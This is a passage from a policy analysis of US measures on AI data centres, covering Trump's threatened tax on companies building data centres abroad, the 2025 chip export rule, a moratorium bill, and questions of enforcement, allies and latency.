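Trump didn't give a rate, a start date or a list of companies. *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (Inquisitr, 2026) notes that he also didn't explain how the government would impose the tax or under what legal authority. The White House repeated his remarks in a summary but published no policy that day, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), still called it a proposed tax. No order, bill or draft rule seems to have followed by early December.

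Only Congress can impose a new tax. The Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but Democrats take control of both houses in January. The President has more power over export licences and could in principle refuse them for American companies' own sites abroad, but his administration has been doing the opposite. The November chip rule, which includes an exception for American companies, took effect the day before he spoke. In its statement on the rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world.

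The conflict with the Gulf projects is even sharper, because the administration helped to arrange them. The only example Trump gave of a project he would stop was in Finland. He didn't name the company, but Stan notes that Google had announced €13 billion of investment at four Finnish sites in September. Finland was one of the 18 favoured partners in the 2025 rule, and it applies the European Union's rules on environmental assessment and energy reporting. If the tax applied to projects in Finland but not in the Gulf, it would push American computing towards the Gulf, where projects are less transparent.

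The wording also leaves room for avoidance. A tax on American companies that "build" abroad might not apply to the Abu Dhabi campus, because an Emirati developer is constructing the buildings. Other companies could avoid the tax in the same way by leasing from a foreign owner.

The longer the delay a company would avoid by moving, the higher the tax needed to deter it. In the earlier example, a gigawatt building cost $9.6 billion and each month saved was worth $80 million. A 10 percent tax on the building would cost $960 million, cancelling out the benefit of saving 12 months. It would take a 50 percent tax to cancel out the benefit of avoiding a five-year wait for the grid. A company deterred from moving would still face the delay at home, so some of the capacity would open late or not at all.

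Taxes on data centres at home could instead push computing elsewhere. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen (2026) in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that such taxes give companies a reason to move computing to another state or country with lower taxes, and that coordination between governments would reduce this incentive. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how many companies would leave.

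Another proposal is to tax the purchase of computing, because customers are harder to relocate than data centres. If an American customer paid the same tax on computing from Virginia as from Finland, the supplier couldn't avoid the tax by moving. But a company that uses its own data centres doesn't buy that computing, so the tax would have to cover internal use as well.

### Enforcement, allies and nearby users

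The 2025 chip rule would have been the easiest of the three to enforce. A few companies design nearly all the chips it covered, BIS already licensed their exports, and approved buyers would have had to account for what they received. Smugglers and front companies could still have got some chips through, but a gigawatt campus needs hundreds of thousands. The moratorium's domestic half would also be fairly easy to police, because researchers can see new campuses in satellite images. Upgrades inside finished buildings are much harder to spot, so the Energy Secretary's power to inspect would matter there. Tax authorities already have large companies' accounts, so collecting Trump's tax would be simple once Congress had settled which companies owed it.

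Allies would have the most to lose from the moratorium bill, which would probably cut off Japan and Britain at first, along with every other country. The chip rule protected 18 partners but offended many other friendly countries, and the move to separate negotiations was partly an attempt to avoid that problem. Trump's threat already gives host countries reason to worry, because a government that has set aside land and power for an American campus can't tell whether the tax will apply there.

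Some services also need computers near their users. Washington is about 13,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so by Qu and colleagues' method a user in Mumbai would wait about 160 milliseconds for a reply from a Washington data centre, well over their limit of 100. The chip rule allowed for this by letting a company keep a quarter of its computing outside the partner countries and use it for inference. The bill would let existing foreign sites keep running but stop American hardware from going to new ones, even for ordinary services. Trump didn't say whether his tax would apply to sites that serve local customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all run data centres overseas, and a tax on expanding them would mostly raise the price of serving foreign customers who wouldn't have used American data centres anyway.

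All three could begin without an international agreement, because the US government has authority over American companies and most of the best chips. The chip rule could have worked without one for as long as Chinese chips remained a poor substitute. The tax could keep American companies at home but couldn't stop a foreign company from building on the Finnish site. The bill depends most on other governments, since it aims to slow AI everywhere. Its findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to slow down if other countries did the same. The export ban is a way to press other countries to join, but that pressure would weaken each year as they found other suppliers.
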